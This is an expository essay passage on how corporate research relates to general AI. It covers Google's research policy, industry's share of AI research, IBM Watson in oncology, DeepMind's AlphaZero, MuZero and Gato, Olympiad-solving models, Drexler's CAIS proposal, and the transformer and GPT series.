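Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) wrote in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* that Google's research aimed to bring practical benefits to users "within a few years at most". Teams usually wrote production or near-production code from the first day. They seldom built elaborate prototypes, because that would delay improvements to the company's services. The same team typically explored an idea, wrote the software and helped run the service. Welsh (2012) wrote in a blog post of the same title that most research at Google took place during the daily work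 of building products.

Spector and colleagues denied that this ruled out long-term research. They tried to "factorize" long projects into shorter steps that had measurable results and might each have commercial value. In the worked example, dividing the project this way would add by-products and let the company stop early. The policy led to multi-year projects including Google Translate and Google Health. The company changed the direction of Google Health when it did not seem to be succeeding.

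Spector and colleagues called their approach "hill-climbing", after a method of searching for the highest point by always stepping uphill. A walker who does this in fog may stop on a small hill and never reach the mountain, because the path to it first leads down. The researchers thought the approach suited computer science, where great results usually combine many small steps, but admitted that it might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions. They also admitted that working so close to products probably favoured incremental research and made it easy to miss new developments. To compensate, Google brought in visiting academics and interns and supported some more radical projects, such as self-driving cars.

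A self-driving car is an ambitious goal, but driving is a fixed task. Every research programme the paper describes has a use in view, and the paper does not mention general intelligence, which fits Goertzel's impression of the company five years earlier. Google's managers wanted to present their organization well, so their admissions are probably better evidence than their claims of success. The policy made sense for AGI only if Google could reach it by improving its products step by step. Nobody could check in 2012 whether this was possible, though the transformer's origin in translation research suggests that product work could get Google at least part of the way.

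### How much of AI research companies control

Companies' incentives matter more to the whole field if companies control most of its resources. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's role in AI research in a 2023 paper in *Science*. MIT Sloan summarized the paper as showing that industry was taking the lead in basic AI research, traditionally the work of universities. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies made 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 benchmarks, companies had the best model, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Their share of publishing grew less. At leading conferences, 22% of papers had at least one industry author in 2000, and 38% did in 2020.

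Companies have since kept their lead in building models, but they account for a small and possibly shrinking share of published research. According to Stanford HAI, they produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own, and universities produced one. Yet companies accounted for only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, and the number of their papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. The flow of new AI PhDs into industry has levelled off, with about 63% of those in the United States and Canada going to industry in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

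Funding shows a similar peak. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, looked for industry funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because not every paper declares its funding. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may be publishing more through their own channels. Companies that worried about spillovers and kept their best results secret would also publish fewer papers, so the fall doesn't show that they were doing less research.

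Company and university researchers write papers together less often than they would if they chose co-authors at random. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found this in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, which covers about 127,000 AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to classify the authors' institutions. Klinger and colleagues had found a university author on 60% of company papers, but random mixing would probably have produced an even higher figure, because academics far outnumber company researchers.

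These studies measure who does AI research and who pays for it. A company that controls most of the field's computers could devote all its resources to AGI or none. Researchers have to look at the content of the papers to find out what companies prefer to study.

### Whether research has become narrower

Klinger and colleagues picked out the articles about AI, roughly 110,000 in their first draft, from the 1.84 million on arXiv up to August 2020. They then sorted the abstracts into more than 550 topics using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

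They measured diversity in three ways. The first was how evenly the research was spread over the topics, and the second was how different the topics were. The third combined the two by multiplying each pair of topics' shares of the research by the distance between them, then adding up the results. For example, two topics at a distance of 0.8 with half the papers each would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one topic grew to 90% of the papers, the score would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

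On the two measures that include evenness, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. To compare companies with everyone else, Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on language, computer vision, advertising, recommendations and the hardware for deep learning, and academics did more on health, law and ethics.

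The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues ran regressions on 188 organizations with at least 75 AI papers each, controlling for how much each one published. Companies were usually less diverse, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 5 of 18 versions. In their first draft, they had suggested that a few prolific, narrowly focused technology companies accounted for the overall gap. Stanford and MIT were also among the narrowest organizations, along with Google and Microsoft, although these estimates were imprecise. The study could not show that companies caused the field to narrow. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found industrial research growing while AI research narrowed, but this does not show that one caused the other.

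Later work supports the idea of a narrowing but suggests that it began earlier. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. Inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and then rose, perhaps because deep learning overshadowed everything else. Klinger and colleagues had found that diversity increased during the first five years of that rise. The difference may come from their use of arXiv, where 94% of the AI papers they found dated from after 2012, when new groups of researchers were starting to use the site.

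Word-based measures of research diversity can also mislead. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports an apparent loss of diversity in the health and life sciences after 2022, but much of that loss disappeared when the analysis excluded 105 stock phrases. The same study describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI.

A narrow range of research topics is different from narrow AI, which refers to what a finished system can do. A field with 500 topics might produce 500 programs that each do one job. If everyone instead worked on one general learning method, the field would have very little diversity but might produce a general system.

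A single language model can translate and do many other tasks, so AI research topics have become more concentrated while the systems have become broader. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, nearly a fifth of that year's total. Language-model methods also spread into computer vision, while neural machine translation, once a major topic at the main language conference, stopped growing.

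Diversity could still matter if AGI needs an idea from a neglected field. Deep learning was once such a field. Researchers had introduced many of its key concepts by the 1980s, but Klinger and colleagues note that the hardware, software and data to use them at scale arrived only in the 2010s. The graphics chips that helped make it practical were developed for video games. A company that had judged neural networks by their results in 1995 might reasonably have dropped them.

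### Why companies fund basic research anyway

Companies do pay for research that rivals can copy, partly to recruit. Good researchers often want to publish and to work on large questions, and may turn down a job that offers neither. Google published 13 papers in 2003 and 279 in 2011. Spector and colleagues counted educating future hires among the benefits of sharing results. A research group can therefore be worth its cost even if its main project fails, provided it attracts people who later improve the company's products.

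Research also helps a company use other people's ideas, an ability that economists call absorptive capacity. A team that already trains large neural networks can test a rival's published method quickly, while a company without such a team may not see why the method matters. Spector and colleagues listed a lower risk of "getting blindsided" by new technology among the reasons for companies to invest in research. Because of spillovers, a company loses some of the benefit of its own discoveries, but it also gains from everyone else's if it employs people who understand them.

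Another reason for large companies to look for general methods is that they have many products to use them in. Suppose a new method costs $500 million to develop and adds $20 million a year to the profits of any product that uses it. A start-up with one product would need 25 years to recover the cost, even without discounting. A company with 40 suitable products would recover it in less than eight months. Rivals may learn the method too, but they will gain less from it if they lack the data and computers to apply it. Klinger and colleagues give this as one reason why companies publish.

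Their data on research topics fit this argument. Companies were over-represented in research on advertising, but also on recurrent networks and deep reinforcement learning, which are general methods with uses in many fields. Ahmed and colleagues observed that AI lacks the usual division of labour in which universities do basic research and companies apply it. Google's transformer was an advance in basic research that went into products almost immediately.

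A company could satisfy all these motives without wanting AGI. It could hire good researchers, keep up with the field and develop general methods, then stop whenever the work no longer helped its products. But it would already have the staff and computers for an AGI project if the odds came to look closer to 4% than 1%. Fear of a rival would then also become a reason to spend, as it did for OpenAI's competitors by 2025 and 2026.

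## Can a system built for one domain be extended to others?

Engineers have often carried a method from one domain to another, but they have seldom extended a finished system without rebuilding much of it. This difference determines how much of each success a company can reuse if it hopes to reach general intelligence through its products. IBM tried to extend Watson, its quiz-playing computer, to medicine. DeepMind applied the method it had used for Go to other games and later to mathematics, training new networks each time.

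### IBM's Watson

IBM wanted a public challenge that would rival Deep Blue and serve its business. It chose *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which three contestants race to answer clues on almost any subject and lose money for wrong answers. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) named health care among the fields where Watson's technology might later help professionals make decisions. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that Watson beat two human champions at IBM's laboratory in New York State in January 2011, after almost four years of work.

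For each clue, Watson's software generated many possible answers. Separate algorithms then scored each candidate and attached a confidence to each score. Another program used machine learning to weigh the algorithms against one another, combined the scores into an overall confidence, and decided whether to press the buzzer. This took about three seconds. The software could also split a clue into parts. One clue called for the northernmost of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States. The software first had to find the four (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then compare their positions.

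The confidence estimate mattered as much as the answers. Ferrucci and colleagues gave the example of a system that can correctly answer 40 out of 100 questions. It would get 40% right if it attempted all of them, but 80% if its confidence estimates were perfect and it attempted only the 50 with the highest confidence. Their target for beating champions was to attempt about 70% of the questions and get more than 80% of those right.

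Watson needed wide knowledge. In a sample of 20,000 past clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer wanted, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues. Preparing knowledge by hand for those 200 kinds would have left most clues uncovered, so the team built general tools for analysing ordinary text. But the task was narrow. Nearly every clue had a short factual answer, and IBM and the producers left out clues that used pictures or sound.

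IBM then hoped that Watson would read medical studies and patients' records and find new approaches to cancer treatment. In 2017 the health news site STAT investigated the resulting product, Watson for Oncology, in an article republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The product's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen physicians at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. It searched the medical literature only for background to show the doctor. After nearly six years of work, the physicians had covered seven types of cancer.

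Most studies of the product measured how often it agreed with doctors. It agreed about 33% of the time at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it, and up to 96% of the time for some cancers elsewhere. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the system could reproduce existing practice. Its trainers taught it which treatments they preferred, and it did not learn from whether patients survived.

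A second hospital, MD Anderson in Houston, tried to build its own adviser on Watson and gave up after more than three years. STAT put the cost at $60 million, while Current Analysis' *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022) gives $39 million. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, told STAT that her team spent countless hours getting the machine to read patients' records, which are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Her more basic difficulty was that even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few to show which small groups respond to which drug. The failure was also partly administrative, since an audit found that the project had broken purchasing rules.

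IBM had discontinued Watson for Oncology and a related genomics product by 2021, according to Advisory Board (2021). Advisory Board also quotes the economist Shane Greenstein as saying that the MD Anderson project had set "the highest bar possible" for an immature technology. IBM spent more than $5 billion on companies whose data would help train Watson, then sold its Watson health business in 2022.

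Each clue Watson faced on *Jeopardy!* had one agreed answer, which somebody had usually already written down, but questions about cancer treatment often have no agreed or written answer. MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* described the problem as circular, because Watson needed data that experts had already organized, and no expert had yet done this for the most valuable questions. Anyone can label a tree for a self-driving car, but labelling a medical image may take someone with decades of training. IBM had to solve this problem again in each new field, so the quiz show system saved it much less work than it had expected. IBM was also in a hurry, because by 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. A more patient company might have found a more modest use for the same tools.

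### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs developed in the opposite way. At each stage, the researchers removed something that applied only to one game, then retrained the program from scratch.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and started from random play, but it still relied on two facts about Go. Rotating or reflecting the board leaves a Go position equivalent, so the program could turn each position into eight for training. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss.

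AlphaZero dropped both assumptions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, pointed out that neither holds in chess, where pawns move only forward and many games are drawn. They also stopped tuning the search for each game. Apart from the rules and the size of the board, the one setting that changed was the amount of random variation in the moves the program tried. AlphaZero repeats four steps:

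1. **Network.** A neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. **Tree search.** The program explores what might follow, 800 times for each move during training. It favours moves that have a high probability, lead to positions with good forecasts, or have had little attention so far. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π.
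3. **Self-play.** The program chooses moves for both players according to π until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network's weights so that *v* moves closer to *z*, and *p* closer to π. The next games use the new weights.

The quantity that training reduces is:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

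The sum runs over all moves. The last term discourages very large weights; θ stands for the weights and *c* is a small constant.

Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and forecasts a result of 0.2. The search favours the second move more than the network did, dividing its 800 explorations into 200, 560 and 40, so π is 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05. The player goes on to win. The forecast error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The sum over moves, using natural logarithms, is about 1.10, and would fall to 0.75 if *p* matched π exactly. The update therefore raises the forecast for this position and shifts probability towards the second move.

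The loop works because searching ahead usually gives better moves than the network's first estimate. Training builds some of that improvement into the network, so the next search starts from better estimates and can find even better moves. The program never needs examples of good human play.

Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against the strongest available programs for 100 games each:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Practice games | Training time |
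|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 | 21 million | 34 hours |

In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have directed its search to far better candidate moves. Some of AlphaZero's margins of victory need qualifying. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which may have weakened it. In Go, AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, far less than DeepMind's strongest version.

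The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. Earlier chess programs were built around chess knowledge, and nobody had found rules of thumb that worked for Go. Silver and colleagues thought AlphaZero's type of network was less suited to chess and shogi than to Go, which makes the result more impressive. In Go, the same rules apply at every point on the board and stones interact mostly with their neighbours, while a chess queen can cross the whole board in one move.

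However, only the method carried over. Each game had its own network, and nothing one network learned helped another. Their outputs were also incompatible. The chess network had 4,672 outputs, one for each way of moving a piece, while the Go network had 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

AlphaZero used the rules of each game to work out the position that would follow each move in its search. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, instead learned to predict what the search needs after each imagined move: any immediate reward, the likely final result, and the probabilities of the next moves. It did not have to predict the board itself. The program still supplied a list of legal moves in the real position, but not in the imagined ones. MuZero played the same three board games about as well as AlphaZero or better, and the same method learned 57 Atari video games. Like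 AlphaZero, it needed new training for each game.

Every version required a clear reward and practice that was fast and harmless. The rules of chess determine the winner immediately and unambiguously, and AlphaZero played more than 1,300 practice games a second on several thousand of Google's specialized chips. A program learning to treat cancer the same way would wait years for each result, and its early treatments would be random, as AlphaZero's early moves were. MuZero does not remove this obstacle, because it needs a very large amount of experience to learn the rules of its world. The method extends to any domain that somebody can turn into something like a game, which includes much of mathematics and programming but little of medicine.

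### One network for hundreds of tasks

DeepMind also tried to build a single broad system. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a program that used one set of weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures, holding a conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm.

Gato is a transformer trained much like a language model. Reed and colleagues converted all their data, including text, into sequences of tokens. They cut images into small squares, gave each button press a number, and rounded measurements such as the force on a robot's joint to one of 1,024 values. The network learned to predict the next token wherever that token was text or an action. To play a game, it received the screen as tokens and produced another token, which the program converted into a button press.

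Most of Gato's training data were recordings of specialist programs, each of which had learned one task by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues kept the recordings in which the specialist had done well, and trained Gato to imitate them. Gato did not replace the specialists, because somebody had to build them first. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the specialist 100%, Gato scored over 50% on more than 450 tasks. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

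Training Gato on many kinds of tasks made it worse at Atari games. It did at least as well as an average human in 23 of them, while a network of the same size and design trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small, at 1.2 billion weights, so that it could control a robot in real time. They thought a larger version might close the gap, which is plausible because a network with limited capacity has to share it among all its tasks.

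A general system should also learn new tasks faster than a specialist, but Gato's results were mixed. Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from the training of a smaller version of Gato. They then gave it a few demonstrations of each task and compared it with networks that had trained on less varied data or had no prior training.

| New task | Effect of training on everything | Effect of training on text and images only |
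|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in order in a 3D world | No better than training on that world alone | Helpful |
| Atari boxing | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

Previous training seems to have helped when the new task resembled something in it. The 3D world looks fairly natural, so training on photographs helped there, whereas the boxing game looks like nothing else in the data. Gato did better on a real robot. All its earlier stacking practice had been with a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Reed and colleagues also added simulated demonstrations to Gato's training,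 which may account for part of the difference.

Later programs worked around these limits in two ways. *RoboCat* (2023) followed Gato's training procedure but used only robot arms, where tasks have more in common. It trained on 240 tasks and learned 13 more from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations each. It then practised new tasks, and the recordings became training data for the next version. *REGENT* (2024) describes a program that looks up relevant examples while it plays. It adapted to unfamiliar Atari games from as few as 10,000 steps of recorded play, without any change to its weights, and outperformed an open copy of Gato that had trained on about ten times as much data. Access to the right examples evidently mattered more in that comparison than the amount of earlier training.

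### Specialists and generalists on the same problem

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, allows a more direct comparison. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, applied to mathematical proofs instead of games. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. This meant AlphaProof's attempts could be checked immediately and without error, as AlphaZero's games could be under the rules of chess. For practice, DeepMind used a version of its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove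 each one, and training on the successful attempts made the language model better at harder problems. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a program that uses rules to derive facts about geometric figures.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants managed, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, some solutions took up to three days, and neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof's creators acknowledged limitations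 on other kinds of difficult problems when the full account appeared in *Nature* the next year, according to Nature Asia (2025).

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini scored 35 points. It read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI's entry also solved five of the six problems, and both companies used general-purpose reasoning models, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025).

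This comparison shows that a model with a wide range of other uses could be adapted to reach a level that dedicated systems had just missed. It is not a clear victory for general systems, because the two sides had a good deal in common and the general model had another year of progress behind it. The specialist systems of 2024 contained language models, and AlphaGeometry 2's was based on Gemini. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google had given the 2025 general model extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a selection of good solutions to study, and hints on how to approach Olympiad problems.

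The contest can no longer separate the two approaches, because both now produce perfect scores. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of 666 human contestants achieved. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI and to one from Axiom Math, a start-up that specializes in mathematics. All four scored a perfect 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

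AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, is a better case for specialized systems. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 its second version far outperformed its rivals in a blind test against structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and in 2024 two of its creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its designers built knowledge of proteins into the network. The network compares a protein with related ones from other species, because parts that evolve together are often close to each other in the folded shape. It also represents positions and rotations in space directly.

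Protein structure prediction suited a specialized system like AlphaFold. Laboratories had spent decades measuring well over 100,000 protein structures and depositing them in a public database, and anyone could score a prediction by its distance from the measured shape. Little of this information appears in ordinary prose. A text model can learn a great deal of mathematics because people explain their mathematical reasoning in words, but nobody writes out the positions of a protein's thousands of atoms in sentences. AlphaFold still uses a general method, attention, which is also the basic operation of the transformer. A general model also doesn't need to match AlphaFold if it can run AlphaFold and use the result.

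### Could many narrow systems add up to a general one?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that general intelligence could consist of many narrower systems working together, which he called "Comprehensive AI Services", or CAIS. In a talk transcribed as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, compared CAIS to a large company, which can do things no single employee could because it divides the work among chemists, accountants and engineers. He saw little to gain from merging them in one mind, since chemistry and accounting have little to do with each other and can be learned separately.

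Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile covering part of the space, and broader services are larger tiles. A computer could find the right service by representing tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, and choosing the service whose vector points in the direction closest to the task's. For vectors of length 1, similarity is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. If a task is (0.8, 0.6), a service at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while one at (0.6, −0.8) has a similarity of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Vectors used in practice have hundreds of entries, but online shops already used the same calculation to match customers with products, and a computer could search ten million vectors in milliseconds.

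The existing services would not cover some tasks. For these, Drexler proposed further services that would develop new services on demand, at a higher cost and with some delay the first time. Much of the proposal's generality comes from these, because a collection of existing tools can do only what its makers foresaw. A service that could build a competent tool for any new task would itself be doing what people expect of AGI. Drexler largely accepted this, writing that integrated services that could keep expanding would constitute general AI, and that his picture differed from the usual one mainly in not assuming a single agent.

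Goertzel had already argued in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012) that integration was the bottleneck. In his view, general intelligence depends on structures that emerge across a whole system, and these appear only if the parts are closely adapted to one another. Evolution adapted the parts of the brain in this way, but engineers who build each part separately and connect them at the end should not expect the same result. This extends his earlier argument with Pennachin against building the parts of a mind in isolation.

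One of Drexler's own examples partly supports Goertzel. Drexler cited a translation network in which one component sends sentence fragments to a few of thousands of small "expert" networks, and the experts specialized without anyone assigning them roles. This shows that division of labour is useful inside a broad system. But the experts had trained together on the same task from the start, so they had adapted to one another in the way Goertzel thought necessary.

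Watson's separate parts did combine well. Its algorithms were only loosely connected, but they worked together because each scored candidate answers, and a learned rule could add up the scores. Drexler's services would have no such common measure. A chemical model and an accounting program answer different questions, so something has to decide what each should do and what its results mean for the other.

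*SEAgent* (2025) tested a related choice with programs that learn to operate computer software by trial and error. Training one model on several applications at once gave worse results than training a specialist for each, which seems to favour Drexler. The researchers then used successful recordings from the specialists to train a single model, which kept practising on all the applications. This model outperformed both the first general model and the specialists taken together, so specialization was useful as a stage of training.

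Drexler revised part of his view after large language models appeared. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he wrote that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a unified system would be too complicated, though he did not think the point was decisive. He still expected developers to adapt general models to particular jobs, because a specialized version is often cheaper and more reliable. He also saw the growing chains of models and tools as evidence for his account.

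Those chains handle integration differently from the vector matching that Drexler described in 2019. A general language model breaks a request into steps, selects a tool for each, writes the instructions and reads the results. Drexler did predict that neural networks would use ordinary software through much the same interfaces as people do. Text works well as a common format because most tools already have instructions written in words or code. Engineers can therefore add a new tool by giving the model a description it can read, without redesigning the rest of the system.

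Errors can still accumulate between the parts. If a job needs ten consecutive steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time, unless the model detects a failure and tries again. Detecting failures requires enough knowledge of each subject to recognize an implausible result, even from a tool that outperforms the model in that subject. Coordinating specialized tools therefore takes broad knowledge that the tools themselves cannot supply. The many services Drexler described have come into use, but mostly with a general model coordinating them.

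## How did predicting the next word become a general-purpose method?

The general language models that now coordinate other tools descend from a translation program. In 2017, researchers at Google designed a network to translate English into German and French. Within three years, OpenAI had trained the same kind of network to predict web text and found that it could also answer questions, translate and do simple arithmetic without being trained specifically for those tasks. Researchers still disagree about why this worked. Developers later added other kinds of training and made all of it far more efficient, so the models of 2026 are not the product of prediction alone.

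### The transformer

Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most translation networks of the time were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a summary in a fixed-size list of numbers. A word from fifty places back could affect the translation only if some trace of it survived fifty updates of that summary. The updates also had to happen in order, so training could not make full use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Some of these networks supplemented recurrence with a method called attention. The transformer dropped recurrence and relied on attention to relate words to one another.

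Google Translate's mistake with the canal lock in 2007 is the kind of problem that attention handles well. To interpret "lock" in "The boat waited in the lock", a transformer goes through these steps:

1. It represents each token as a vector, which also encodes the token's position.
2. It multiplies each vector by learned weights to get three new ones. The query stands roughly for what the token needs to know, the key for what other tokens can match it on, and the value for the information it passes on.
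3. It compares the query for "lock" with the key of every token. Each score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, divided by a constant.
4. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to one.
5. It adds up the values of all the tokens in those proportions. The total helps to form the new vector for "lock".

In symbols, with *Q*, *K* and *V* for the tables of queries, keys and values and *d* for the length of a key, the calculation is:

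Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The conversion in step 4 is called "softmax". Suppose the scores for "boat", "waited" and "lock" are 2, 0 and 1, and ignore the other words. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total. The proportions are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Two-thirds of the information added to "lock" comes from "boat", and later layers can use that information to choose *esclusa*, the Spanish word for a canal lock, over *cerradura*, a lock on a door. Training adjusts the weights behind the queries and keys because better matches lead to better translations, so nobody has to write rules for which words matter to which.

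An n-gram model can't make use of distant context, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of just five words to count. Attention compares words by their content, so "boat" can affect how the model represents "lock" from two words away or two hundred, even in a sentence that nobody has written before. Related words also have similar vectors, so what the network learns about kettles can improve its predictions about teapots. But attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

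Vaswani and colleagues' transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English–German test, more than two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. Och had found in 2005 that each doubling of the text added half a point, so a gain of two points from extra text would have taken about four doublings, although Och measured this on Arabic and with a different type of system. The transformer also did well on English grammar with little adjustment. But the translation and grammar systems were both still narrow, each trained separately on its own labelled examples.

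### From product reviews to GPT-3

In April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, OpenAI found an early sign that a network trained only to predict text could learn other useful things. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its 4,096 internal units learned to track whether a review was favourable. Using this "sentiment neuron" alone, they sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, slightly better than a strong earlier method that had learned from labelled reviews. The network wrote favourable reviews when they fixed the unit at a high value and unfavourable ones when they fixed it at a low value.

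The network learned to track a reviewer's mood without being taught what an opinion was. Tracking the mood helped it predict many later characters, because an annoyed customer is more likely to write "broke" than "love". However, the network was trained only on product reviews, and its advantage largely disappeared on other kinds of text.

Radford and other colleagues then switched to the transformer. They kept only the half that produces the output, in which each token can attend only to earlier ones, and trained it on books. The result was GPT-1, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". Its successors used nearly the same design at a much larger scale.

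| Model | Year | Weights | Training text | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books | 512 tokens |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | 1,024 tokens |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens from the web, books and Wikipedia | 2,048 tokens |

GPT-1 still needed extra training on labelled examples for each task. With it, the model set new records on 9 of the 12 tasks that OpenAI tried, including answering exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers also tested the model without the extra training. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Its scores on such tests rose steadily during pretraining but stayed well below those of the versions with extra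 training.

OpenAI's work on GPT-2 focused on these untrained abilities. The researchers got summaries by adding "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the web write it before a short version of a long text. The summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 translated French to English poorly, scoring 11.5 BLEU, but OpenAI had tried to remove pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of training text. It answered about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly.

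GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. A user might write a few French sentences with their English translations, then another French sentence, and the model would continue with a translation. On the same French test it scored 39.2 BLEU. It correctly answered 71% of a set of trivia questions after seeing examples and 64% without any. People trying to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

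GPT-3 was much less reliable on other tasks. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance, even though its translations depended on choosing the right meaning of thousands of words. It had the ability in some form, but the question did not bring it out. GPT-3 was therefore broad and uneven, and any single test was a questionable measure of what it had learned.

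### Why prediction might lead to general ability

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, set out an explanation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis of the title is that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when the model, data and computation grow enough. Branwen's argument concerns what is left to learn at each stage of training. It uses the error of a model that predicts one character at a time, in bits:

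| What the model has learned | Error per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 bits |
| How common each letter is | About 5 |
| Which words exist | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | Under 3 |
| Enough grammar for sentences to make sense | About 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| What a person knows | About 0.7 |

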